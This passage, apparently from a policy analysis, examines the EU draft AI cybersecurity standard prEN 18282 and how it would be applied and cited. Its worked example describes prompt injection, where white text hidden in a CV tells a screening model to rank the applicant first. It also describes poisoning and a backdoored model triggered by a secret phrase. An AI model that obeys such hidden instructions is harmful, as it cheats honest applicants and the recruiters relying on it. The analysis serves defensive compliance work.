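The duties will apply on these dates even if prEN 18282 is still a draft, and they will not apply sooner if it is ready early. Some accounts of the Omnibus still tie the dates to the standards, a confusion that goes back to the Commission's proposal. Under that proposal, the duties would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids to compliance were available for the listed uses, and twelve months after for regulated products, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest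 possible dates. The legislators dropped this mechanism and kept the dates. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives them without any condition.

Fixed dates also give committee members better incentives. Under the proposal, a company that wanted more time before the duties applied would have had a reason to delay the standards. Now a late standard cannot postpone the duties, and it leaves providers without the presumption of conformity when the duties start to apply. But as December 2027 approaches, the committee will be under more pressure to finish and more tempted to publish a weak text.

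The Omnibus gave no such relief to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, for whom the Commission has not even requested a standard. The cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems is forecast for publication in January 2027, 44 months after the Commission requested it in May 2023. At that pace, a standard for general-purpose models requested in January 2027 would be published in September 2030. A fairer estimate, because the law now exists, counts only the 27 months from the start of the drafting project and puts publication in spring 2029. Either way, developers would release and replace several generations of frontier models before the standard was published.

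### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying in the EU, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. It concluded that large technology companies had too much influence over rules that will affect people's fundamental rights. The European Commission responded by citing a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had started in March 2025. The Commission said the survey showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

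The two figures are closer than they look. If 55% of 143 people work for companies or consultancies, about 64 do not, and moving eight people into that second group would give it a majority. Freelance consultants could account for the difference, since someone who advises AI companies is grouped with the consultancies in one count and could be classed as independent in the other. Some people may also not have replied to the survey. The Commission's figure combines civil society with regulators and professors, so it does not show how many of the experts speak for the people whom AI systems affect.

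Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the survey results are on an internal platform, and the member list there shows only which national organisation appointed each expert. The Commission says it has no official statistics of its own. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which deals with risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold these documents, although five officials from the AI Office unit that follows the committee can log in to the platform. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about who said what.

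Even a reliable count for the whole committee would not show who wrote the cybersecurity draft. The foreword to prEN 18282 attributes the text to Working Group 5 and gives no names. The members' interests may conflict. A provider of high-risk systems would benefit from a test that is cheap and easy to pass, while a firm that sells security testing would benefit from an expensive one. Readers could judge a requirement better if they knew who had proposed it.

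The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes engineers who know how the systems work, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to bar people with conflicts of interest, but a rule could still require the committee to publish who employs them.

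EU law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standardisation, and all four follow JTC 21. The small firms' organisation leads Working Group 2, and the consumers' organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this, with average yearly grants of €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, the workers' organisation, but the grants have to cover all their standardisation work, from toys to machinery. The Commission concedes that the length and cost of the process remain obstacles. A large company can assign an engineer to a single draft for two years, which probably gives it more influence over the details than a headcount would suggest.

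### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, partly about a letter in which the European Commission (2025) denied responsibility both for what CEN and CENELEC write and for how they go about writing it. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 26 September and asked to inspect the Commission's documents (Anjinho, 2025). In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted more responsibility for the process, but still not for the technical content.

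The reply did not satisfy the European Ombudsman on openness. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had ruled only on access to finished standards. This left open whether the public might also have a right to see agendas, minutes and lists of participants, a question the Commission had treated as closed. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

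The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to her office's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

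Both sides can find support in this outcome, but it is limited. Because CEN and CENELEC are private, the European Ombudsman could judge only how the Commission supervised them. She did not rule that JTC 21 was balanced or that its drafts were good, and she cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions.

For prEN 18282, the suggestions also came late. Working Group 5 had written the draft in private, and the public consultations in Germany and Lithuania had ended four months before the decision. More openness could still help with the next version, which may have to address comments left out of the first. It could help even more with a standard for general-purpose models, since drafting has not begun.

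## Applying the draft cybersecurity standard to an AI system

The forty-person company that sells CV-screening software has no cited cybersecurity standard to follow, but it can start preparing with the draft, prEN 18282. The draft sets out seven steps for a provider: describe the system and its surroundings, look for weaknesses, work out who might exploit them, judge the risks, choose measures, test them and document the result. The company's main worry is hidden text. An applicant can type an instruction to rank them first in white letters on a CV's white background. The recruiter won't see the instruction, but the language model inside the software will read it.

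### What the public can read of the draft

CEN-CENELEC's free sample of the enquiry draft contains the introduction, the scope and the first part of the definitions, and stops on page 13 of about 55. It gives only headings for the annexes and for clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements. CEN-CENELEC's German member sells the full text from €149.80, and SFS (2026), the Finnish standards organisation, let registered users read it during the enquiry.

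Commentary describes the draft only in part. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) discusses it in some detail, but the paper relies on a January 2026 version that it could not quote because of confidentiality rules. Most of the discussion is inference from Article 15 about what any standard under it would have to address.

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, runs a public guide to AI security called the AI Exchange. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, its founder, Rob van der Veer, is also an elected co-editor in the European work on AI Act standards. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, Van der Veer (2025) told the OWASP board that the project had contributed its security framework to the AI Act security standard. The OWASP AI Exchange also credits seventeen volunteers, one of them from OpenAI, with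 reviewing the standard in summer 2026. The guide therefore probably resembles parts of the draft, but readers cannot determine the draft's requirements from it.

The text may also have changed since May, because JTC 21's working groups met again in October 2026, in what CEN-CENELEC called the "final stretch" before publication. So the headings of clauses 5 to 12 show which subjects the company has to address, but its choices under each heading in this example are one reasonable approach, not requirements from the draft.

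### Circumstances and assets

Clause 5 sets up a general framework, and the company's own work starts with clause 6, which covers the circumstances in which the system operates. CEN-CENELEC distinguishes a system's environment, the long-term physical, digital and organisational factors around it, from its circumstances, the short-term conditions that shape a risk. Here, the environment includes the web portal where applicants upload their files, the employers' databases of past applications and the connection to the licensed model, which runs on its developer's servers. A circumstance might be a week in which a popular vacancy attracts 3,000 applications and the recruiter has time to read only the top fifty. An applicant would gain far more from a hidden instruction in that week than when twelve people apply and the recruiter reads every CV.

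The company then lists its assets, meaning whatever an attacker could usefully steal or change. Annex D of the draft lists AI-specific assets and is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. Security evaluators presenting at the ICCC, a conference on the Common Criteria method for certifying IT products, described the assets in prEN 18282 as "well defined".

The company's list might include the system prompt it wrote to tell the model how to rank applicants, the old CVs and recruiters' ratings it used to adapt the model, the applicants' files and the finished ranking. The licensed model belongs on the list too, but the company cannot protect the weights because the developer holds them. It can only choose its developer carefully and restrict what its own software sends to the model and accepts back.

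### From a weakness to a risk

Clause 7 deals with vulnerabilities, clause 8 with threats and clause 9 with risks. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, and a threat is something that could exploit it. The risk depends on how likely the weakness is to be exploited and how much damage that would do.

The white text works because of two vulnerabilities. First, the language model receives the company's ranking instructions and the applicant's CV as a single run of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from material to assess. Second, the company's own software extracts every character from a file, including those a human reader could not see. The company can repair only the second vulnerability. It is a fault in ordinary document-handling code, however, and the draft deals only with AI-specific security, so it is debatable whether clause 7 covers it. The company would be wise to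 record it anyway, since the attack depends on it.

The obvious threat is an applicant who wants an interview. The attack costs nothing and takes no technical skill. A recruitment agency that earns a fee for each placement has a stronger motive and could put the same sentence into hundreds of CVs.

CEN-CENELEC defines two versions of this attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system crafted instructions as input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker embeds them in data that the system processes later, such as a document or a web page. White text in a CV fits the indirect version if the user is the recruiter, who never typed the instruction. But if the portal passes each upload straight to the model, the applicant is arguably also a user, and the injection is direct. In both cases, the company cannot treat what arrives through the portal as a trusted request.

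To judge the risk, suppose that one applicant in a hundred hides an instruction during the busy week and half of these attempts succeed. Fifteen of the thirty people who try it then reach the top fifty, and up to fifteen honest applicants lose their chance of an interview.

How serious this is depends on whose loss counts. CEN-CENELEC defines cybersecurity risk in terms of "loss or disruption", and a note adds that threats may exploit weaknesses and "thereby cause harm to an organization". Under that definition, the company's risk is an annoyed customer, and harm to the fifteen applicants does not count. Working Group 5 probably did not intend this, since the draft also contains the AI Act's broader definition of risk, which counts any harm, and the draft's introduction mentions harm to fundamental rights. Nannini and colleagues similarly object that ISO/IEC 42001, an international management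 standard for AI, manages risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act's rules on quality management are about risk to people outside it.

The applicants' loss may be considered again at the end of clause 9, where a heading links the acceptance of risks to the measures for controlling risk in the AI system as a whole. prEN 18282 does not establish its own risk management system. A separate draft, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the company would have to pass its finding on to whoever applies that standard, though in a firm of forty people the same employee may apply both.

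### Five kinds of attack and five functions

Clause 10, the longest part of the draft at about twelve pages, groups its measures by the five kinds of attack from Article 15(5). Each kind has the same five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

A training firm could attempt data poisoning by planting records of invented star employees who all took its course, so that the tool learns to favour people who have taken it. In model poisoning, an attacker might publish a free language model for others to build on. The model would rank CVs normally but give the top score to any CV containing a secret phrase.

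An evasion attack manipulates the input rather than the training. For example, an applicant might replace a few words in a CV with synonyms and move from 400th place to 20th. In a confidentiality attack, an applicant might upload many slightly different CVs to work out the scoring criteria, or try to find out whether a particular person's CV was in the training data.

Neither the Act nor the public part of the draft defines the fifth kind, model flaws. The corresponding test in clause 11 is headed "Model or algorithm exploitation testing", which suggests the term means weaknesses that a developer left in by accident. A tendency to score longer CVs higher would be an example, because applicants could exploit it by padding theirs.

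White text can fall into more than one row. Evasion is the best match, because CEN-CENELEC defines it broadly enough to cover any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. CEN-CENELEC's definition of data poisoning is broader than the wording of Article 15(5) and includes data that a system uses or retrieves while running. The white text is therefore also data poisoning if an employer keeps the CV in a database and the tool retrieves it for later vacancies. An instruction that makes the model reveal its scoring criteria would also be a confidentiality attack.

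Another candidate is subclause 10.6, outside the grid, which covers threats related to generative AI models, including large language models, and is probably where the draft deals with prompt injection. The subclause takes up less than a page, since clause 11 begins on the same page in CEN-CENELEC's German edition, and it may only refer readers back to the grid. Even so, a company whose whole product depends on a language model has good reason to buy the full draft just to read this subclause.

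The public definitions cover two of the five functions. "Detect" means identifying an attack or an attempted attack. "Control" means limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time. Auditors usually use the word more broadly, for any specific safeguard they can check. "Prevent", "respond" and "resolve" presumably have their ordinary meanings. For white text, the company might fill in the row as follows.

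| Function | Purpose | Possible measure against hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop the attack from working | Read each page as an image, so that the model receives only text a person could see |
| Detect | Notice an attack or an attempt | Compare the visible text with all the text in the file and flag any difference |
| Respond | Act on the attack | Withhold the score and send the CV to a recruiter |
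| Resolve | Remove the cause and repair the damage | Correct the software and rank the affected applicants again |
| Control | Limit the consequences | Score each CV in a separate session, so that one file cannot lower the others' scores |

None of these measures gives complete protection. Reading the page as an image does not stop an instruction in tiny grey letters, or one in an ordinary sentence that a busy recruiter would skim past. Detection can also flag harmless CVs, because some templates contain invisible formatting text. If this happens for 2% of the 3,000 applicants, the recruiter has sixty more CVs to read, which is more than the original shortlist.

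The damage also depends on what the model can do. Nannini and colleagues list ranking candidates, booking interviews and drafting rejection emails among the tasks of agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision) used in recruitment. According to them, prEN 18282 includes an example of an email assistant whose task requires permission to read messages but not to send or delete them, and a warning about letting an agent run code without restriction.

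They argue that a written instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a safeguard, because the model may disregard it, for instance after someone injects a contrary instruction. The limit has to be in the software interface, which should not offer deletion. The CV-screening company could apply this by giving the model only one function, returning a score. An instruction to email a rejection to every other candidate would then fail because the model could not send email.

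This does nothing to prevent the original attack, though, because the model has permission to return a high score. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, who found that current defences do not prevent agents from doing harm within their permitted powers. Another analysis they cite concluded that existing defences against prompt injection cannot be highly trustworthy, highly useful and fast all at once. The company can therefore make its tool harder to fool and limit the damage, but it cannot rule the attack out. The draft's fourth principle likewise states that providers cannot eliminate every cybersecurity risk.

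The draft's treatment of agents may also lag behind the research. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Kim survey and OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents, released in December 2025, came too late for the January version. Working Group 5 had four more months before the enquiry version appeared, so it may have taken them into account there.

### Testing

Clause 11 largely groups its tests by kind of attack, with headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality and exploitation of the model or algorithm, and one for composite and red-team testing. A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker. Composite testing presumably combines several attacks. For example, one CV might carry white text that extracts the scoring criteria, and the next might contain the exact words those criteria reward. Separate tests for confidentiality and evasion could each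 miss this combination.

Suppose the company writes 500 fictitious CVs that don't deserve a place on the shortlist, then copies each one and adds a hidden instruction in white text to the copy. It runs both sets through the tool. If 20 of the altered copies reach the shortlist and none of the originals do, the attack succeeded in 4% of cases. The two sets differ only in the white text, so nothing else can explain the change in rank.

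The result depends heavily on what the testers know. A tester who, like an ordinary applicant, knows nothing about the system prompt and has one try might get the 4%. A tester who has read the prompt and can revise the instruction fifty times might succeed with a third of the CVs. The draft has a subclause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, so Working Group 5 evidently saw the problem. The company should probably report both figures. Applicants cannot read the system prompt at first, but they can share what they learn, so after a few months the better-informed attacker may be more realistic.

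Someone then has to decide whether 4% is good enough. In the scope, CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and clause 11 ends with a subclause on acceptance criteria. That subclause starts on the same page as clause 12, so it too is less than a page long. It could set thresholds, or it could require providers to set and justify their own. That choice will affect whether the standard is precise enough for the Commission to cite.

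Clause 11 also has a heading on life cycle triggers, presumably the events after which a provider has to test again. The company's most likely trigger is the developer replacing the licensed model with a newer version, which the company does not control. A hidden instruction that used to fail might then work, or the reverse, even though the company has not changed its own software. The company would need advance notice of such updates, and could ask for it in its written agreement with the developer.

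### Documentation and alternative measures

Clause 12 has separate headings for documenting circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and measures and testing, in the order the work is done. Other subclauses in the draft link vulnerabilities, threats and measures to one another. An auditor could therefore trace the record from the busy week with 3,000 applicants to the model's inability to separate instructions from content, then to the applicant's motive, the fifteen lost interviews, and the image-reading measure with its test result. The auditor would easily notice a threat with no measure against it or a measure that nobody tested. A complete record would still not prove that the measures work well, because that depends on the quality of the tests and on the threshold.

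The last heading in clause 12 covers the instructions for use. The company might tell employers not to switch off the hidden-text check and to have a person read any CV that it flags. An employer who ignores these instructions could remove much of the protection, so the system's security depends partly on customers whom the company cannot supervise.

While the draft is unfinished, the company can compare its file with the *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor. The guideline divides the cybersecurity requirement into parts, such as resistance to alterations of use, and sets out measures for them. Following it would not create a presumption of conformity.

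Under Principle 3 in the draft's introduction, a provider may use alternatives where particular techniques are "not reasonably attainable", provided that it can justify them in its technical documentation. The company would need this for model poisoning because it cannot inspect the licensed model's weights or training data. It might instead rely on the developer's written assurances and test the model's behaviour for suspicious triggers. Without such a provision, a small firm that builds on somebody else's model might be unable to comply.

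The public part of the draft does not define "reasonably attainable", so a provider could use the phrase to justify leaving out many techniques, arguing that they are too expensive or that its engineers have no experience with them. An auditor could ask whether comparable firms use those techniques, but CV-screening companies assess their own compliance, so the same company writes the justification and decides whether to accept it.

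It is also unclear how binding the principle is. Introductions to standards do not normally contain requirements, but this one tells users to interpret and apply the whole document in accordance with its principles. If Working Group 5 wants to limit the exception, it would do better to move the exception into the numbered clauses and state what evidence a justification needs.

The draft, prEN 18282, has no normative references, which are other standards that a provider must follow to comply with this one. A provider can therefore apply it without buying other documents, but its own clauses must contain every binding requirement and test method. Working Group 5 adapted the draft's definition of data poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090, an international document on AI security. Nannini and colleagues describe that document as guidance without testable requirements, so it could not have supplied binding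 tests. They also point out that nobody has published a table matching the two documents, so a company that uses both has to work out the overlap itself.

### Conventional cybersecurity

The draft's introduction limits the standard "exclusively" to AI-specific aspects. Conventional requirements for the infrastructure "remain applicable but are outside the scope". CEN-CENELEC's project abstract limits the scope in the same way, and Danish Standards, which runs Working Group 5's secretariat, presented the draft as a standard for threats specific to AI systems.

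ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommended treating AI security as an addition to an organisation's existing security practices. Standards for passwords, networks and software updates already exist, and a second set for AI systems might contradict them. Experts in AI attacks such as model poisoning also may not know how to configure a firewall.

The Commission seems to have wanted a broader standard at first. The proposal that opened the project, BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, quotes an early draft of the Commission's request, in which the Commission asked for measures against attacks on training data and models and against attacks that exploit "the underlying ICT infrastructure". The proposal's own scope, which the enquiry draft repeats almost word for word, concentrates on AI-specific vulnerabilities.

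The boundary between AI-specific and conventional cybersecurity is hard to apply because a single attack can involve both. If someone steals a recruiter's password and moves a friend to the top of the finished ranking, they alter the output of a high-risk AI system, which Article 15(5) is meant to prevent, but the method is conventional and does not involve the model. If the thief instead uses the password to change the ratings on old CVs, and the company later trains the model on them, that is data poisoning, which the draft covers. However, the best prevention might be a second login step, which is conventional cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's definition does not settle such cases, since it describes conventional cybersecurity only as cybersecurity that is not AI-specific.

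Annex B, on organisational controls, is the closest the draft comes to covering conventional cybersecurity. It recommends an AI management system, good software engineering practice and the inclusion of AI in the organisation's information security management. The annex is only informative, so a provider could ignore all three recommendations and still claim to follow the standard. The draft's scope does mention organisational solutions, the requirements in clause 10 may include some, and the quality management standard covers part of the subject. But a company that defends carefully against white text might still pass an audit against prEN 18282 even if its administrators all share one password.

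Other rules and standards can fill most of this gap for the CV-screening company. It can use ISO/IEC 27001, and the Cyber Resilience Act may also apply. The company would have to keep its evidence for these separate and avoid suggesting that conformity with prEN 18282 covers them.

### Why the exclusion matters for frontier developers

The developer of the licensed model has more to lose, because an attacker who copies the model's weights can run it on other machines, without the developer's monitoring or limits on use, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copy. Preventing this theft is probably the most important part of a frontier developer's duty under Article 55, but the draft seems to largely omit it.

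The notes to CEN-CENELEC's definition of a confidentiality attack suggest that it does not cover an intruder who breaks into the developer's network and downloads the file of model weights. They state that confidentiality attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", and this intruder does not need the model's outputs. The notes give the example of model extraction, in which an attacker typically sends a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers. The definition itself is worded more broadly. It refers to extracting, inferring or reconstructing sensitive information, and names model parameters, which are the weights. The general definition of an attack also includes attempts to steal an asset.

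This and the exclusion of conventional cybersecurity make the narrower reading more likely. But notes in standards explain a definition and do not normally add requirements, so a developer or auditor could still argue for the broader reading.

It is also unclear whether the draft covers insiders. Like Article 15(5), it addresses "unauthorised third parties", and an engineer with legitimate access to the weights is not obviously a third party. Article 55 has no such restriction, and it also covers physical infrastructure.

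None of this makes the draft defective for its purpose, because Working Group 5 wrote it for high-risk systems, whose providers often do not hold the weights. Principle 1 allows others to apply it to systems that are not high-risk, and a frontier developer could learn something from its sections on poisoning, extraction through queries and prompt injection. Nannini and colleagues consider the standards for systems and the Code of Practice for models complementary, and hold that neither can replace the other. However, a customer who hears that a frontier developer "follows the European AI cybersecurity standard" could easily mistake this for a statement about the weights.

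The evaluators at the ICCC proposed a method that could narrow the gap. They start from the AI-specific assets in prEN 18282 and apply traditional penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. If the asset is a file of weights, the testers can try querying the model, using a stolen password or exploiting a badly configured server, without first deciding whether the route is AI-specific. An auditor of a frontier developer would need the same freedom, because a thief could use any of these routes.

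## Deciding whether a standard earns the presumption

Once CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282, the AI cybersecurity standard, the Commission must decide whether to cite it in full, cite it with restrictions that remove the presumption of conformity from certain parts, or refuse to cite it. In the closest precedent, from January 2025, the Commission cited three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment but restricted them, partly because they let people use a device without a password. prEN 18282 also leaves companies some choice about how to protect their products, so the Commission may restrict it too.

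### How the assessment works

The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), a guide for its own officials, divides the assessment into three steps. Officials first check formalities, such as whether the Commission requested the standard and whether anyone has raised concerns about inclusiveness. They then identify which clauses support which legal requirements. Finally, they judge whether those clauses satisfy the requirements, considering the standardisation request and the state of the art. A single failure should normally prevent citation. In justified cases, the Commission can still cite the standard with a notice that excludes the presumption for whatever the standard fails to satisfy.

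The guide calls for "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty" and states that a thorough technical assessment is not always appropriate. A citation therefore shows that officials found the standard's text adequate, but it does not show that anyone tested a system built to the standard by attacking it.

For many other EU laws, the Commission relies on outside experts called harmonised standards (HAS) consultants. According to CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, they assess a draft before the enquiry, during it and again before the formal vote. If the last assessment is negative and the drafters cannot fix the problem, the drafters can abandon the project or publish the text without its link to the law. A published European standard therefore may not give a presumption of conformity.

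The Commission decided to use its own staff to review standards for the AI Act, mainly from two AI Office units, with help from its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. One of those units also sends the observers who advise JTC 21, and they can warn the drafters about a problem long before the final review. But officials who have followed a text for years, and perhaps told its drafters that an approach was acceptable, may find it harder than an outsider would to reject the text.

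### What the checklist asks

The officials will use the consultants' checklist, which the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, under some of the criteria, a standard should be coherent with EU legislation and should not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably. A clause that only required "an appropriate level of cybersecurity" would probably fail, because it would give the provider no more detail than Article 15 does.

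Requirements must also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that told the CV-screening company to "filter suspicious CVs" would leave the company to decide what counts as suspicious. If the standard instead told it to send a recruiter every CV containing text invisible to a human reader, two auditors could check the same files and agree on whether the company had complied. The company could still choose its own software, since that choice would not affect the auditors' finding.

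Tests must be reproducible and appropriate, so that a provider can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The toy cylinder easily meets this criterion, but a test of a language model may not. Suppose that instructions hidden in CVs succeed in 4% of cases on average. Repeated tests with 500 fresh CVs each would usually find between 12 and 28 successes. If the limit were 20, the same software could pass one test and fail the next. A standard would therefore have to specify the number of attempts and how to allow for chance. A test that tries only one outdated attack would be reproducible but not appropriate, because software could pass it every time and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

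The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer or its competence and resources. A rule that every toymaker must employ three experienced safety engineers, for example, would shut out a small firm with safe toys and let in a large one with dangerous toys. A rule about the size of loose parts would avoid both problems.

In a footnote to the 2016 guide, the European Commission says that standards should not define who performs the tests. A cybersecurity standard could therefore describe an attack in detail and set the pass mark, but under the normal drafting rules it could not require an independent team to carry out the attack. The conformity assessment procedure in the AI Act determines whether an outsider tests the system, and for hiring tools the Act leaves the assessment to the provider.

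### The review of February 2025

The Commission tried out the checklist in February 2025, when about a dozen officials from several units and the Joint Research Centre reviewed all the draft AI Act standards. According to the Commission, the main faults concerned the level of detail of the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The drafters also learned from the review what gaps remained and what the Commission expected of them.

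The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman which drafts had which faults, or whether the requirements were too vague or too narrow. The cybersecurity project was only four months old, and Working Group 5 had another fifteen months before its text went out for enquiry, so the review is weak evidence about the present draft. Still, two of the faults resemble questions the draft leaves open: where AI-specific security ends and conventional cybersecurity begins, and how a provider passes its findings on to whoever applies the separate risk management standard.

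### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission also considered whether existing international standards could support the Act. The obvious candidate for the quality management duty in Article 17 was ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI published in 2023. The Commission found it unsuitable because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ fundamentally from the Act's.

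Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified older applicants. The company risks complaints, lawsuits and lost customers, but that risk may be small if the applicants never learn why they were rejected. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not they find out. A company could manage its own risk well and ignore the harm to applicants. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286, which the Commission cited in October 2026.

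The same objection could apply to prEN 18282, which contains both a narrow definition of cybersecurity risk and the Act's broader definition of risk. If clause 9 uses the narrow definition to decide which risks are relevant, a provider could leave out the harm to applicants who lose their interviews. The Commission would then have a precedent for objecting.

### EN 18031, a security standard with restrictions

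The Radio Equipment Directive is an EU law on products that transmit or receive radio signals, such as phones, routers and smart toys. Its security rules took effect on 1 August 2025. As BSI, the British standards organisation, summarises them, equipment must not harm the network, must protect personal data and privacy, and must support features that protect against fraud. CEN and CENELEC wrote one part of the EN 18031 series for each rule.

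These standards rely heavily on decision trees, which are sequences of questions that end in a pass, a fail or "not applicable". For a baby monitor that streams video to a parent's phone, an assessor using an access control tree might ask whether the manufacturer intends the video to be public, then whether something else already restricts access, and finally whether the monitor has a mechanism to do so. If all the answers are no, the monitor fails. The standards also contain assessment criteria, which set out what the assessor should examine and sort solutions into implementation categories, such as digital signatures and secure communication for software updates.

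This is much closer to the toy cylinder than a general instruction to assess risks would be. But *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) attached four restrictions when it cited the series.

| Restricted text | Parts of EN 18031 | Reason | When the presumption falls away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" | All three | They justify and illustrate but set no specifications | These sections never give one |
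| Clauses 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2, on default passwords | All three | They let the user go without a password | If the manufacturer uses that option |
| Clauses 6.1.3 to 6.1.6, on access control for toys and childcare equipment | Part 2 | Some permitted kinds of access control may not work with parental control | If the product does not ensure parental or guardian control |
| Clause 6.3.2.4, on assessing secure updates | Part 3, on equipment that handles virtual money | No listed method is enough by itself to protect financial assets | Whenever the clause applies |

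The password restriction shows why a reproducible test may not be enough. Two assessors could follow the standard correctly and always agree that a device without a password passes, even though anyone nearby could get into it. The Commission objected to what the standard allowed, not to uncertainty about how to apply it.

The restrictions also differ in how easily a manufacturer can avoid them. According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, a manufacturer that requires a password keeps the presumption and can assess its own product. If clause 6.3.2.4 applies to a payment device, however, no design will restore the presumption, and the manufacturer must have a notified body assess the device. When the Commission issued the guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to do these assessments.

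The Commission could instead have refused to cite the series until CEN and CENELEC had corrected it. But the security rules were due to apply just six months later, and a refusal would have left every manufacturer without a presumption because of a few clauses. The 2016 guide recommends a notice where officials can explain the defect briefly. It warns against citing a seriously defective standard without a notice and informally asking the drafters to correct it, because there is no guarantee that they will do so in time.

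That warning applies to the shortcut CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025, which lets JTC 21 defer comments on a draft to the next edition. If the first edition contains a serious known defect, the Commission should, under its own guidance, exclude the affected part from the presumption or refuse to cite the standard, despite any promise to correct the defect later.

In December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2499* (2025) cited five other radio standards without restrictions. Several of them cover access to the radio spectrum, where a laboratory can measure a device's frequency and power. Security is harder to measure, which may partly explain the difference.

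The same decision replaced three older standards but kept the old versions legally effective until June 2027 to give manufacturers time to adapt. If the Commission did this for AI, a flawed first edition could still give a presumption of conformity for eighteen months after the Commission had cited a better one.

### How prEN 18282 might fare

The draft appears to meet the formal requirements. The Commission requested it, and it has an annex relating it to the Act's requirements. It has no normative references, so providers do not have to follow a chain of other documents. The 2016 guide treats such chains as a possible fault. Someone might question whether the process was inclusive, but a refusal on that ground seems unlikely now that the Ombudswoman has found no maladministration in how the Commission supervised it.

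Principle 3 is the bigger difficulty. It lets a provider use alternative measures where particular techniques are "not reasonably attainable". The 2016 guide lists as a fault any choice that the legislator did not provide for and that lets a company get around a requirement. Defenders of the principle could answer that the legislator did provide for choice, because Article 15(5) requires certain measures only "where appropriate".

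That defence only partly works. A measure against poisoned training data may be inappropriate for a system that isn't trained on data, in which case Article 15(5) lets the provider leave it out. If a measure is appropriate but expensive, the provider might call it unattainable under Principle 3, but Article 15 still requires the provider to protect the system. An open-ended version of the principle would therefore probably fail the checklist.

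A standard with an open-ended option might still earn the presumption if that option is limited. In EN 18031-2, the list of permitted kinds of access control for toys ends with "others". The European Commission left that option in but required parental or guardian control whichever kind the manufacturer chose. Principle 3 could work in the same way if the standard stated what an alternative measure has to achieve. The CV-screening company, which cannot inspect its licensed model, could then show that its own tests detect a planted trigger phrase as reliably as the standard requires.

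If Working Group 5 leaves Principle 3 as it is, the Commission could cite the standard but exclude the presumption wherever a provider relies on an alternative. Because the principle is in the introduction, the Commission might also treat it like the "rationale" sections of EN 18031 and say that it gives no presumption. The CV-screening company would then need its own evidence on model poisoning but could still assess itself. A provider of biometric systems, however, would need a notified body under Article 43 of the AI Act for any part of the standard that the Commission had restricted.

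Acceptance criteria could cause more trouble. Suppose that, despite the "objective criteria" CEN-CENELEC promises, subclause 11.9 lets each provider choose and justify its own limit. The CV-screening company, whose software let through 4% of the doctored CVs, sets its limit at 5% and passes. A competitor with the same result fails because it set a stricter limit of 3%. The auditor can't tell from these outcomes which product is safer.

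A standard that lets providers choose their own limit should fail. In its 2016 guide, the European Commission cites a standard that provides only an assessment method and "not the result to be achieved" as an example of inadequate coverage. A limit based on the provider's preference can also be arbitrary. A single number for every high-risk system would be clear but hard to justify, since a 4% attack success rate might be tolerable in a tool that a recruiter double-checks and disastrous in one that controls access to a power station. The drafters could instead prescribe how to work out the limit from facts an auditor can verify, such as the number of people affected and the severity of the harm.

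The Commission would find it difficult to repair a missing limit with a restriction. The password clause was a small, identifiable part of EN 18031, so the Commission could exclude it in one sentence. In prEN 18282, most of the tests in clause 11 presumably depend on the acceptance criteria, so excluding the criteria would leave little for an auditor to rely on. The Commission would have to either refuse to cite the standard shortly before the duties apply or interpret its own checklist leniently.

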